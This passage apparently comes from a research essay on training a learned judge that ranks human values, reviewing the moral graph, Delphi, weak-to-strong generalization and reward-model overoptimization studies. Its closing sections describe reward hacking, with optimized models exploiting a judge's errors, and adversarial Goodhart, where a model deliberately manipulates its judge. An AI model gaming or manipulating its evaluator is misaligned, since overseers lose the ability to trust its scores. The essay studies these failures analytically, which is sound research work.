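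Agrawal and colleagues also show that when a model disagrees with the votes, the votes may be wrong. In one dilemma, a car is heading for four people, and a dog and three cats are on the other side. According to the data, over 99% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The choice model and the network both predicted the opposite, and the researchers suspected an error in the data. Each edge in the moral graph is based on about 15 votes, so some of a judge's apparent errors on held-out edges will actually be errors in the edges.

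The main reason for caution about all these results is that a new traffic dilemma rearranges familiar parts, such as a child or a red light, and the model has already learned how much weight people give to each. A new values card has no such list of parts, so a judge must work out from the text what is relevant. Weights learned from one population also may not fit another. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which still uses this kind of model, learns separate weights for each of 137 countries. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model predicts fewer than half of its training choices correctly.

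### Delphi and judgments of everyday conduct

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, judges actions described in ordinary sentences, which is closer to what a wiser-than judge would do. It was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of people's moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that human evaluators accepted 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model given 30 examples in its prompt, scored 7.3 and 12.7 percentage points lower.

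The developers also tested how the models respond to added details that change the moral situation. Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3, which tended to keep its original judgment as the context became more complex. A model can apparently learn from human judgments that details change a verdict, at least for everyday actions. This matters for the moral graph because each edge holds only in its context.

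Delphi also failed in ways that its average accuracy didn't predict. After its developers put it online in October 2021, journalists reported that it approved of committing genocide if that made everybody happy, a case few people would think to include in a test set. Added details can mislead a judge as well as inform it, and a pleasant phrase in a values card might mislead a wiser-than judge in the same way.

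*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticizes the premise of Delphi, which its developers presented as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning a model of what people think is right. The critics argue that a system that issues moral judgments also creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. They add that if diversity of judgments is a virtue in the training data, the ideal model would have to contradict itself.

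The second objection is weaker against the moral graph, because participants mostly agreed on the direction of its edges and each edge applies only within a particular context. The first objection applies in full, because a wiser-than judge that predicts 94% of votes would describe its voters well, and developers would then use it to decide how other models should act.

### What simple models of moral choice miss

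For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. They asked participants which facts about patients matter, showed them three pairs of patients, and had them explain their choices.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum would instead add the same amount for every year of waiting. Participants also ignored small differences in features they otherwise considered important.

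Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgments or said that more information might change them. On the two pairs that everyone saw, the group split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. The researchers had chosen these pairs because many people in an earlier study answered them differently at different times. If a person would give a different answer next week, no judge can predict both answers, and the same limit would apply to close comparisons between values.

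The interviews didn't measure any model's accuracy, but earlier simulations suggest how such mismatches affect it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who chose by a small decision tree, then fitted a linear model to their choices. The model's error stayed relatively high, and when the mismatch was large, selecting the most informative questions worked about as well as asking random ones. So a developer can't count on better questions to make up for the wrong kind of model.

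A judge built on a language model is less restricted, because its representation of a text can reflect a threshold or an exception. But it can learn such an exception only if the votes reveal it or the base model already represents it. Discipline might be the wiser value for a child who gives up after two minutes but not for one who is already exhausted. If the context is only "When motivation is an issue", the judge can't distinguish the two children.

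### Writing statements that a group will endorse

The most successful judges of this general kind are probably the reward models in two Google DeepMind systems that write statements for groups who disagree. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) collected written opinions from people in the UK on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted statements meant to win the group's agreement, and participants rated them. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how a person would rate a statement, given that person's written opinion.

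For a new question, the system drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rate each one, and picks the statement with the best overall prediction. The researchers tested it on questions left out of training and collected new votes from people. Participants preferred its statements to those of a language model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. It also did significantly better than a version without the reward model's ranking step, so the predictions must have carried over to the new questions to some extent.

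Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It drafts group statements, uses a reward model to predict how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly, using a sample chosen to represent the UK population, with similar results.

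These experiments tested new questions and new people together and had people vote on the results, which is how one would want to test a wiser-than judge. However, the win rates measure whole systems, so a good drafting model can win votes even if the reward model often ranks its drafts wrongly. The reward model is also given an opinion from each person whose ratings it predicts, an advantage the simplest wiser-than judge would lack. A developer could copy this by giving the judge a few values cards from the people concerned.

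As with Leike's simulated deliberations, a new vote can settle whether a group statement succeeded. It can also test how well a wiser-than judge transfers to new cases of the same difficulty, but it can't test whether the judge has identified a value wiser than any that its raters held.

### New wording and new subjects

How a judge computes its score can matter a great deal when the wording changes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model adds a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the base model's representation of an answer, like the simple scoring formula for values cards. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score depends on how much more likely the answer has become during training:

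score = β · ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Direct preference optimization, which helped produce WiseLLama-8B, trains this implicit kind of model. Both designs can use the same base model, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss.

To see why they generalize differently, suppose that the base model's representations stay fixed and training takes one small step on a pair of answers. In the explicit model, the score of an unseen answer changes in proportion to

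h(unseen) · (h(winner) − h(loser))

where h is an answer's representation. An unseen answer gains if its representation is more aligned with the winner's than with the loser's, even if it shares no words with either. In the implicit model the change also depends on the exact words. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that means the same thing, because they compete for the same place in the sentence.

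The researchers tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models ranked nearly every paraphrased pair in the wrong order.

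They then trained both designs on ordinary preference data, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of pairs that each design ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
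| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Answers from another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit design was better whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, it had no such advantage, and the implicit design did better in one of the two cases. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because some test sets are easier than others. This probably helps explain why the implicit chat models did better on mathematics and code than on chat.

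For a wiser-than judge, these results favour the explicit design. GPT-4 wrote all the cards in the moral graph in one format and a similar style. A card written by hand, or by another model in Spanish, could express a familiar value in unfamiliar words. The explicit design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even the explicit models lost about 9 points on paraphrases and translations. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit models also hold for a version that scores an answer by the probability the language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good. A developer could build a wiser-than judge that way.

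### Adapting to people unlike the raters

When a judge is applied to a new group of people, its errors may reflect real differences of opinion between that group and the people it was trained on. A judge trained on Americans could predict American votes perfectly and still be wrong about what Nigerians find wise. Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where even their interview process might work differently.

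One remedy is to show the judge a few of the new person's choices along with the question, so that it can infer their preferences without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested this approach in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. In one experiment, they trained models on simulated people from two groups, then tested them on new people from those groups and from a third group with different preferences. A small GPT-2 model got 92.5% of choices right for the familiar groups but only 69.4% for the unfamiliar one. A simpler model fell from 93.6% to 78.3%.

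The researchers blame the labels. A choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can supply some of the missing information. In the standard model of such decisions, with its units suitably chosen,

strength of preference = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

where each choice counts as +1 or −1. When the researchers added simulated response times, GPT-2's accuracy on the unfamiliar group rose to 87.5%.

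The study also tested GPT-2 on real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. For participants treated as a new type of person, its accuracy was 58.1% after seeing four of their choices and 63.1% after seeing 16. When it also saw response times, its accuracy was 60.5% and 70.5%, respectively. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar people was much smaller than in the simulation, at 2.5 to 5.4 points without response times, but accuracy was low for both groups.

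The paper also proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can't adapt correctly to everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited data. This is weaker than the paper's summary of the result, which describes adaptation as impossible even for expressive models. Under Bradley–Terry, a stronger preference produces a more lopsided split of votes, so a better method could recover the strength of preferences from the votes, given enough varied comparisons.

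In practice votes are limited, and each moral graph participant judged only three stories, fewer than the smallest number of examples in the food experiment. Response times might help, and Kim and colleagues found that Moral Machine visitors also took longer over dilemmas where their model's predictions were less certain. But moral graph participants had to read two cards and a story before answering, so their response times would depend heavily on reading speed. Asking people how sure they are would be simpler.

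### Which changes would hurt a wiser-than judge most?

The largest drop for an explicit model came from a change of subject. Models trained on mathematics fell from 97.1% on new answers of the same kind to 50.5% on chat and code, which is about chance. GPT-2 scored 23 points lower on unfamiliar people in the simulation, but only about 4 points lower on the food choices when it had 16 examples and no response times. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit chat models' scores by about 9 points. New wording could hurt implicit models as much as a new subject.

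A wiser-than judge trained on the moral graph would face all of these changes. New wording is the easiest to prepare for, because a developer can choose an explicit design and add paraphrased cards to the training data without collecting more votes. New contexts will probably be the most common problem, since the votes cover only three scenarios. Performance might drop less than it does between mathematics and chat, because parenting and abortion have more in common and many cards seem to suit both, but nobody has measured the drop for ranking values.

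More training on American answers can't reveal where other people disagree, so the judge needs votes from new populations. Context, wording and population will also often change together. If a mother in Lagos asks in Yoruba whether to send her son to live with his grandparents, all three are new to the judge.

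## Can a judge recognize values wiser than any its raters held?

Every label in the moral graph compares two values that participants already held. A judge trained on these labels faces an ordinary transfer problem when a new card is about as wise as the rated ones but concerns another subject or uses different words. An AI system or an unusually wise person might also propose a card that is wiser than any in the graph. The judge would then have to rank that card above the best value its raters knew, without any labeled examples of such a comparison.

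The simple scoring formula, s(v, c) = w · φ(v, c), shows one way this could fail. The votes determine a direction, w, and cards further along it get higher scores without limit, even though going past the best rated card in that direction may not lead to wiser ones. In the homework case, moving from discipline to curiosity replaces pressure on the boy with interest in him. A card that went further the same way might advise his parents never to require anything of him. It could outscore "Igniting Curiosity", although few voters would call it wiser.

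People can check the judge's verdict only if some of them can see whether the new value is wiser. Raters may find a value wiser once they see it, even if they had never thought of it, and a new vote can then settle the matter. People outside the sample may already live by the value and have written about it, in which case the base model was probably trained on text about it. The hardest case is a value that nobody has held and whose merit people cannot see even after an explanation. Nearly all the evidence concerns easier cases.

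### Did participants recognize values wiser than their own?

To some extent, voters in the moral graph study did recognize values wiser than their own. They judged stories about other people's values and mostly agreed on which value was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 70.3% agreed afterwards that they had learned something about the values of others. The card "Religious Adherence", from the participant who began by calling abortion murder, ended up in a branch of the graph where "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. Under the winning card, the chatbot should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

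The 89% figure may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper describes it in three ways. The main text describes it as the share of participants who found their value's position fair, an appendix as the share who endorsed the winning value over their own, and the abstract as the share who thought the whole graph was fair. The appendix cites the main text for the number, so there was probably only one question, about fairness. Participants also knew how others had voted when they answered, so some may have deferred to the majority.

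The rise of "Informed Autonomy" in the PageRank ordering is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a survey question. The researchers used a language model to find 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These contained 20 distinct values, and "Informed Autonomy" appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). Many of the people whose votes raised it had presumably never faced that decision, so they recognized a value that came from experience they lacked.

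But about 13 participants already held this value. The graph identified the best of the group's values, which is useful, but not a value wiser than any of them. The result also covers only one value in one scenario, and it depends on the assumption that having faced a decision is a sign of wisdom about it.

Klingefjord and colleagues list "Only Human Values" among their method's limitations. They accept that the graph can't go further than human moral progress has, and that it may do poorly in situations wildly different from any people have encountered, or where no human has become wise. They also note that the best value for an AI system may differ from the best value for a person in the same role. No participant had been an AI therapist, for instance, and an AI therapist may need to attend to different things than a human one.

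They contrast their approach with *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. They object that nobody knows how the system should work this out, and that the proposal treats people as black boxes. The moral graph replaces the extrapolation with explicit steps that people have approved. But people haven't approved any steps above the highest card, so a trained judge would be extrapolating there too.

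### Do reasons carry further than rankings?

One response is to teach the judge why one value is wiser than another. Edelman and colleagues argue that representing the structure and justification of values can guide decisions in situations for which nobody stated a value. For example, a ranking of honesty above tact doesn't include the reason honesty matters. If the representation also records that honesty matters because it enables trust, a system in an unfamiliar situation can look for whatever enables trust there.

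Their account of improvement resembles the moral graph study's definition of "wiser". A new value may correct an omission in the old one or settle a conflict between two others. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should come before tact. The rejection of slavery looks like any other change in a bare list of preferences, but it can follow from more general principles when the preferences come with reasons.

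This suggests that a wiser-than judge should learn to recognize a kind of step, such as B correcting an omission in A, which is the same whether the two values are at the bottom of the graph or the top. The judge might then be able to check a moral improvement it could never have found, as a mathematician can with a proof.

The comparison with proofs has a weakness. The rules for checking a proof stay the same however advanced the theorem is, but deciding whether a card omits something important requires knowing what is important. A judge that cannot recognize a consideration will accept a card that neglects it. Edelman and colleagues report no experiment on this. The votes alone would not be enough for one, because they record whether the person in a story became wiser but not which reason persuaded the voter. A developer would have to train on the stories as well, or ask voters for their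 reasons.

### Training strong models on weak models' labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human voters whose ratings train a wiser-than judge. They trained this "teacher" on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger "student" on those imperfect labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. Klingefjord and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that weaker AI systems could evaluate a stronger system's additions to the graph.

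The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

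| Task | Share recovered with plain training | With the most successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

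Reward modeling is the task closest to a wiser-than judge, and it had the poorest results. Recovering 10% of the gap in the example above would raise accuracy from 60% to 62%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results were so much worse than on the language benchmarks.

Their explanation for the gains is that the large model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the labels only have to draw out what is there. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this account for reward models, using small two-layer networks. To explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines what each has learned that the other hasn't.

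If voters make independent errors, those errors partly cancel, so a judge trained on all the votes could also be more accurate than a typical voter without recognizing any value beyond the voters' own. Errors that the voters share don't cancel. In the OpenAI experiments, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In reward modeling, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns that a weak model's biases can pass to the strong one. Voters on the moral graph might share a blind spot of their time, or a bias they picked up from GPT-4's stories.

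### Which fixes would help a judge?

The most successful fix on the language benchmarks adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The research group EleutherAI tried several fixes in a follow-up, and only a version of this one showed "possible signs" of consistent improvement.

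This fix trains a judge of wisdom to favor the base model over the voters, even though the base model's values may be no wiser. The loss doesn't distinguish cases where the voters are wrong and the base model is right from the reverse.

A simpler method helped with reward modeling: before using any labels, the researchers trained the student to reproduce the text of all the answers, good and bad. This probably made the relevant differences more prominent in its representations. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it raised the share recovered to 30% or 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. A developer could copy the first step by training the base model on all the values cards and stories before training it on any votes.

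Burns and colleagues also tried using a series of models, each labeling data for a slightly larger one. This helped with chess, but in preliminary tests it did not improve reward modeling. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a very wise judge through a series of slightly wiser ones.

They also fine-tuned large models on weak labels, then used correct labels only to fit a simple classifier on the models' internal representations. Average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 78%, compared with 72% without the fine-tuning on weak labels and 82% for full training on correct labels. This suggests that a developer might train on the existing quick votes, then fit the final scoring layer on careful judgments from people who have lived by both values, if enough such people exist.

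### Why wisdom is probably harder than these tasks

Burns and colleagues say their experiments may be too easy, partly because human text already contains correct answers to many of the tasks, so the large models had probably seen similar answers in pretraining. Human text also contains values wiser than those of 500 American raters, which is a reason for optimism about going beyond them. But it can't directly show a model a value that no human has held. In one small experiment with images, a student model outperformed its teacher even though its pretraining included no labels, so direct exposure isn't always necessary.

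The other difference is that nobody had trained the large models to imitate small models, whereas pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people write. A judge may therefore learn to predict the voters' answers more easily than it learns which value is wiser. Predicting the voters fits every label, including the mistaken ones, so training does not push the judge toward the wiser value where the voters would choose the other one. A judge that learned only to predict the voters would be like Leike's simulator of public deliberation, and would never rank a value higher for wisdom that its voters could not appreciate.

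The experiments also never tested whether a model could surpass human judgment. In the reward modeling task, the "correct" labels were human preferences, and the student only had to move from a small model's level towards human level.

Finally, the method needs a student that knows more than its teacher. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that general capability is enough. It measured how often social pressure misled nine models. On factual questions, more capable models resisted better (a rank correlation of −0.78), but on moral questions there was no relationship (0.03). The strongest of the nine, GPT-4o, answered only 48.6% of the moral questions correctly before any pressure. GPT-4o is now an old model, and resisting pressure is a different skill from ranking values. Still, a developer can't assume that a better base model makes a wiser judge, and would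 have to test each one.

### Do the gains hold on other datasets?

The OpenAI team tested students on examples like their training examples. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested students on other datasets. They used six datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion. The researchers trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other two in its category.

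With plain training, students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on datasets they weren't trained on, by an average of 2.4 points. On the datasets they were trained on, they did so in 9 of 12 tests, by an average of 1.2 points. In some cases, though, the gain disappeared on a new dataset. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but only matched it on another, called RAIL.

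The distance to the ceiling grew sharply. The ceiling here is a strong model trained on the original labels of the dataset used for the test. The table gives average distances in percentage points.

| Method | Below ceiling at home | Below ceiling elsewhere | Part of the distance elsewhere due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
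| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

A student trained on its home dataset's original labels would still have fallen 5.22 points short on a different dataset. So under plain training, the weak teacher caused only about a fifth of the loss, and the change of dataset caused the rest. If the same held for wisdom, the raters' limits would harm a judge's performance less than unfamiliar subjects would. Judging a value wiser than any in the graph would probably involve both problems.

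Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR as their fix. During training they keep a frozen copy of the pretrained student and penalize the student when its internal representations of the answers move away from the copy's:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance from the frozen copy)

The smallest of the three penalty strengths tested (λ = 0.0001) worked best, and stronger ones generally lowered accuracy. ANCHOR added about 14% to training time in a representative run. It did not always work; for example, a Qwen student trained with it on one helpfulness dataset scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another.

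Anchoring might suit a judge trained on few votes, since it limits how much the votes can distort what the base model learned in pretraining. For the same reason, it could preserve the base model's leanings, such as the leanings towards agency or communion that Christian and colleagues found.

SEAM, a method from another team, is the most similar of the four to the moral graph study. The strong model writes reasons based on principles and the weak model picks the label, much as GPT-4 wrote stories and people voted on them. SEAM had the largest average distances, although it transferred very well in a few cases. Given these results, we shouldn't assume that a stronger model's explanations will improve a weaker judge's labels.

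### Can a model predict later values from earlier ones?

Historical texts allow another kind of test, because people in later centuries held values that few of their predecessors did. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the *ProgressGym* benchmarks from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers described each model's values with 19 numbers computed from its answers to moral dilemmas and questionnaires.

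In the prediction benchmark, an algorithm receives each century's preferences in turn and must produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. More distant centuries count for more. The simplest approach follows the latest preferences. The alternative extrapolates past changes along a straight line (first-order) or a curve (second-order). If people in one century rejected an answer (−1) and people in the next preferred it (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the century after.

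The table shows the better score of two variants of each approach. One variant was trained with a separate reward model, and the other with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use one.

| Approach | With a reward model | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Following the latest values | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.16 | 31.33 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 29.49 | 30.07 |

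Extrapolation helped when training used a reward model and slightly hurt when it used direct preference optimization, which doesn't need one. The highest score came from following values without extrapolating. Qiu and colleagues call these results "merely exploratory". They suggest that direct preference optimization did better because it avoids biases from a reward model's starting point. If they are right, that counts against a wiser-than judge, which is itself a reward model. The results give little evidence that trends in past values reliably predict later ones.

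The historical models are also weak substitutes for people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect trends in values only to a limited extent and that the texts have little cultural diversity. Almost all of the texts are in English. Because the researchers started from Llama 3, even the 13th-century models had learned from modern text.

Later values are not always wiser, a more basic problem that better models would not fix. The benchmark rewards an algorithm for matching the values of later centuries, whatever they were, and the researchers deliberately made no assumption about which direction counts as progress. An algorithm predicting European values from the year 1500 would have earned credit for anticipating later defenses of the Atlantic slave trade. In the texts, religion peaks in the 16th century and falls steeply after the 17th, and people still disagree about whether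 that decline was a gain in wisdom. Anyone using a test that hides later data from a judge therefore needs a separate reason to think the later verdicts are better.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that methods based on past data may amplify existing moral concepts without producing new ones, and they suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead. A wiser-than judge has an easier task, since it only has to recognize a new concept when someone else proposes it. But it scores the card using the base model's representations, and if none of them corresponds to the new concept, the score will depend on which familiar values the wording resembles.

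## What happens when a model is optimized hard against a learned judge?

A developer would use a wiser-than judge either to keep the answers it scores highest or to train a chatbot to raise its scores. Both uses change what the judge has to score. A judge that ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly may do much worse on the top-scoring candidates, because its own mistakes helped raise their scores. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Overoptimization* occurs when further raising the proxy score (here, the judge's) lowers the gold score, the standard that the proxy is meant to approximate. Nobody has measured this for judged wisdom, so the evidence comes from mathematics and from ordinary reward models.

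### How selection favours the judge's mistakes

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N candidates from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose a developer draws 100 values cards for the homework case and has the judge score each one:

proxy score = gold score + error

A card can rank first because it is wiser than the others or because the judge overrates it, and usually both are partly true. Even if the judge's errors average zero over all 100 cards, the judge overrates the winners on average.

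If the gold scores and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 cards has an average proxy score of about 2.2. Half of that is gold and half is error. The best of 100 scores about 3.5, again split evenly. In general, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove. A judge whose errors vary more than the gold scores will mostly select its own errors. But with errors like these the gold score still rises as N grows, so the judge promises too much without doing harm.

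Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the judge gives a perfect score to any card with a certain pious phrase, and one draft in 1,000 contains it. The judge would be right on 99.9% of randomly chosen drafts, but the phrase appears in the winning card about 10% of the time with best-of-100, 63% with best-of-1,000 and over 99% with best-of-5,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification and points out that keeping the high scorers is enough to cause it, even if the optimizer doesn't represent the judge's weakness in any way.

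Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which is how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula doesn't depend on what the judge rewards, because selection uses only a candidate's rank. A candidate that outscores a fraction u of all possible candidates becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely as it was before selection, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners yields the formula. It gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 3.6 for best-of-100, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000.

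### The experiment that measured the decline

Tracking the gold score with human raters would take an enormous number of votes, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights step by step to raise its average score.

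The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·log d)

α describes how useful the proxy is, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the other formula, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

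One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With best-of-30,000, though, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only when the scores are averaged over many questions.

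Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

The moral graph has at most 1,500 votes, many of them repeats on the same pair. This is a bad sign for a judge trained on them, but the threshold may not apply to it. Gao and colleagues' comparisons covered many kinds of instructions, and a judge that only ranks values has a narrower task. Gao and colleagues also expected larger proxies to need less data, and say that some of OpenAI's other internal results showed this. Today's base models are far more capable than any of their proxies.

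The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, and other results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists one study in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards and another in which a larger language model overoptimized less than a smaller one.

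Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method would be wrong for the other. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this may depend on the settings. Gao and colleagues also calculate that if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the proxy k times along the way, and α and β stayed the same each time, the gold score would rise by β·d·log k. This would recover some of the loss due to β but none of the loss due to ordinary noise.

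The experiment measures only how far a judge departs from its raters. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out any difference between the raters' labels and what people really want. For a wiser-than judge, the gold model corresponds to the voters, so any gap between what they vote for and what is wise is in addition to the measured loss.

### Why the gold score turns down

Independent bell-curve noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score never falls under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, an earlier taxonomy's term for cases where a pattern that holds in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit. The card advising parents never to require anything of their son could win the same way.

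Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Strong optimization moves a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. They add that a judge can give the same score to very different things, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. A wiser-than judge might not distinguish a card that someone could live by from one that merely sounds profound, and the second is probably much easier to write. They also warn that a judge trained on an AI system's labels inherits that system's blind spots. This applies partly to the moral graph, because GPT-4 wrote the stories used to build it.

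In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, participants who had thought hard about parenting might also have tended to get cards with gentle wording. A judge could then learn to reward gentle wording, even though selecting for it would not make the cards wiser. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the optimized model deliberately manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Models have become much stronger since 2022, so it would be unwise to use these curves to decide how far a current model can safely be optimized.

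### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Overoptimization also occurs with direct preference optimization, even though it has no separate judge to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this method and two related ones, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, allowed seven amounts of KL divergence, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people.

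Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. When the researchers allowed a lot of divergence, the models often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with IPO. Correcting for the length of the summaries didn't solve the problem, so length can't have been the only feature the models exploited.

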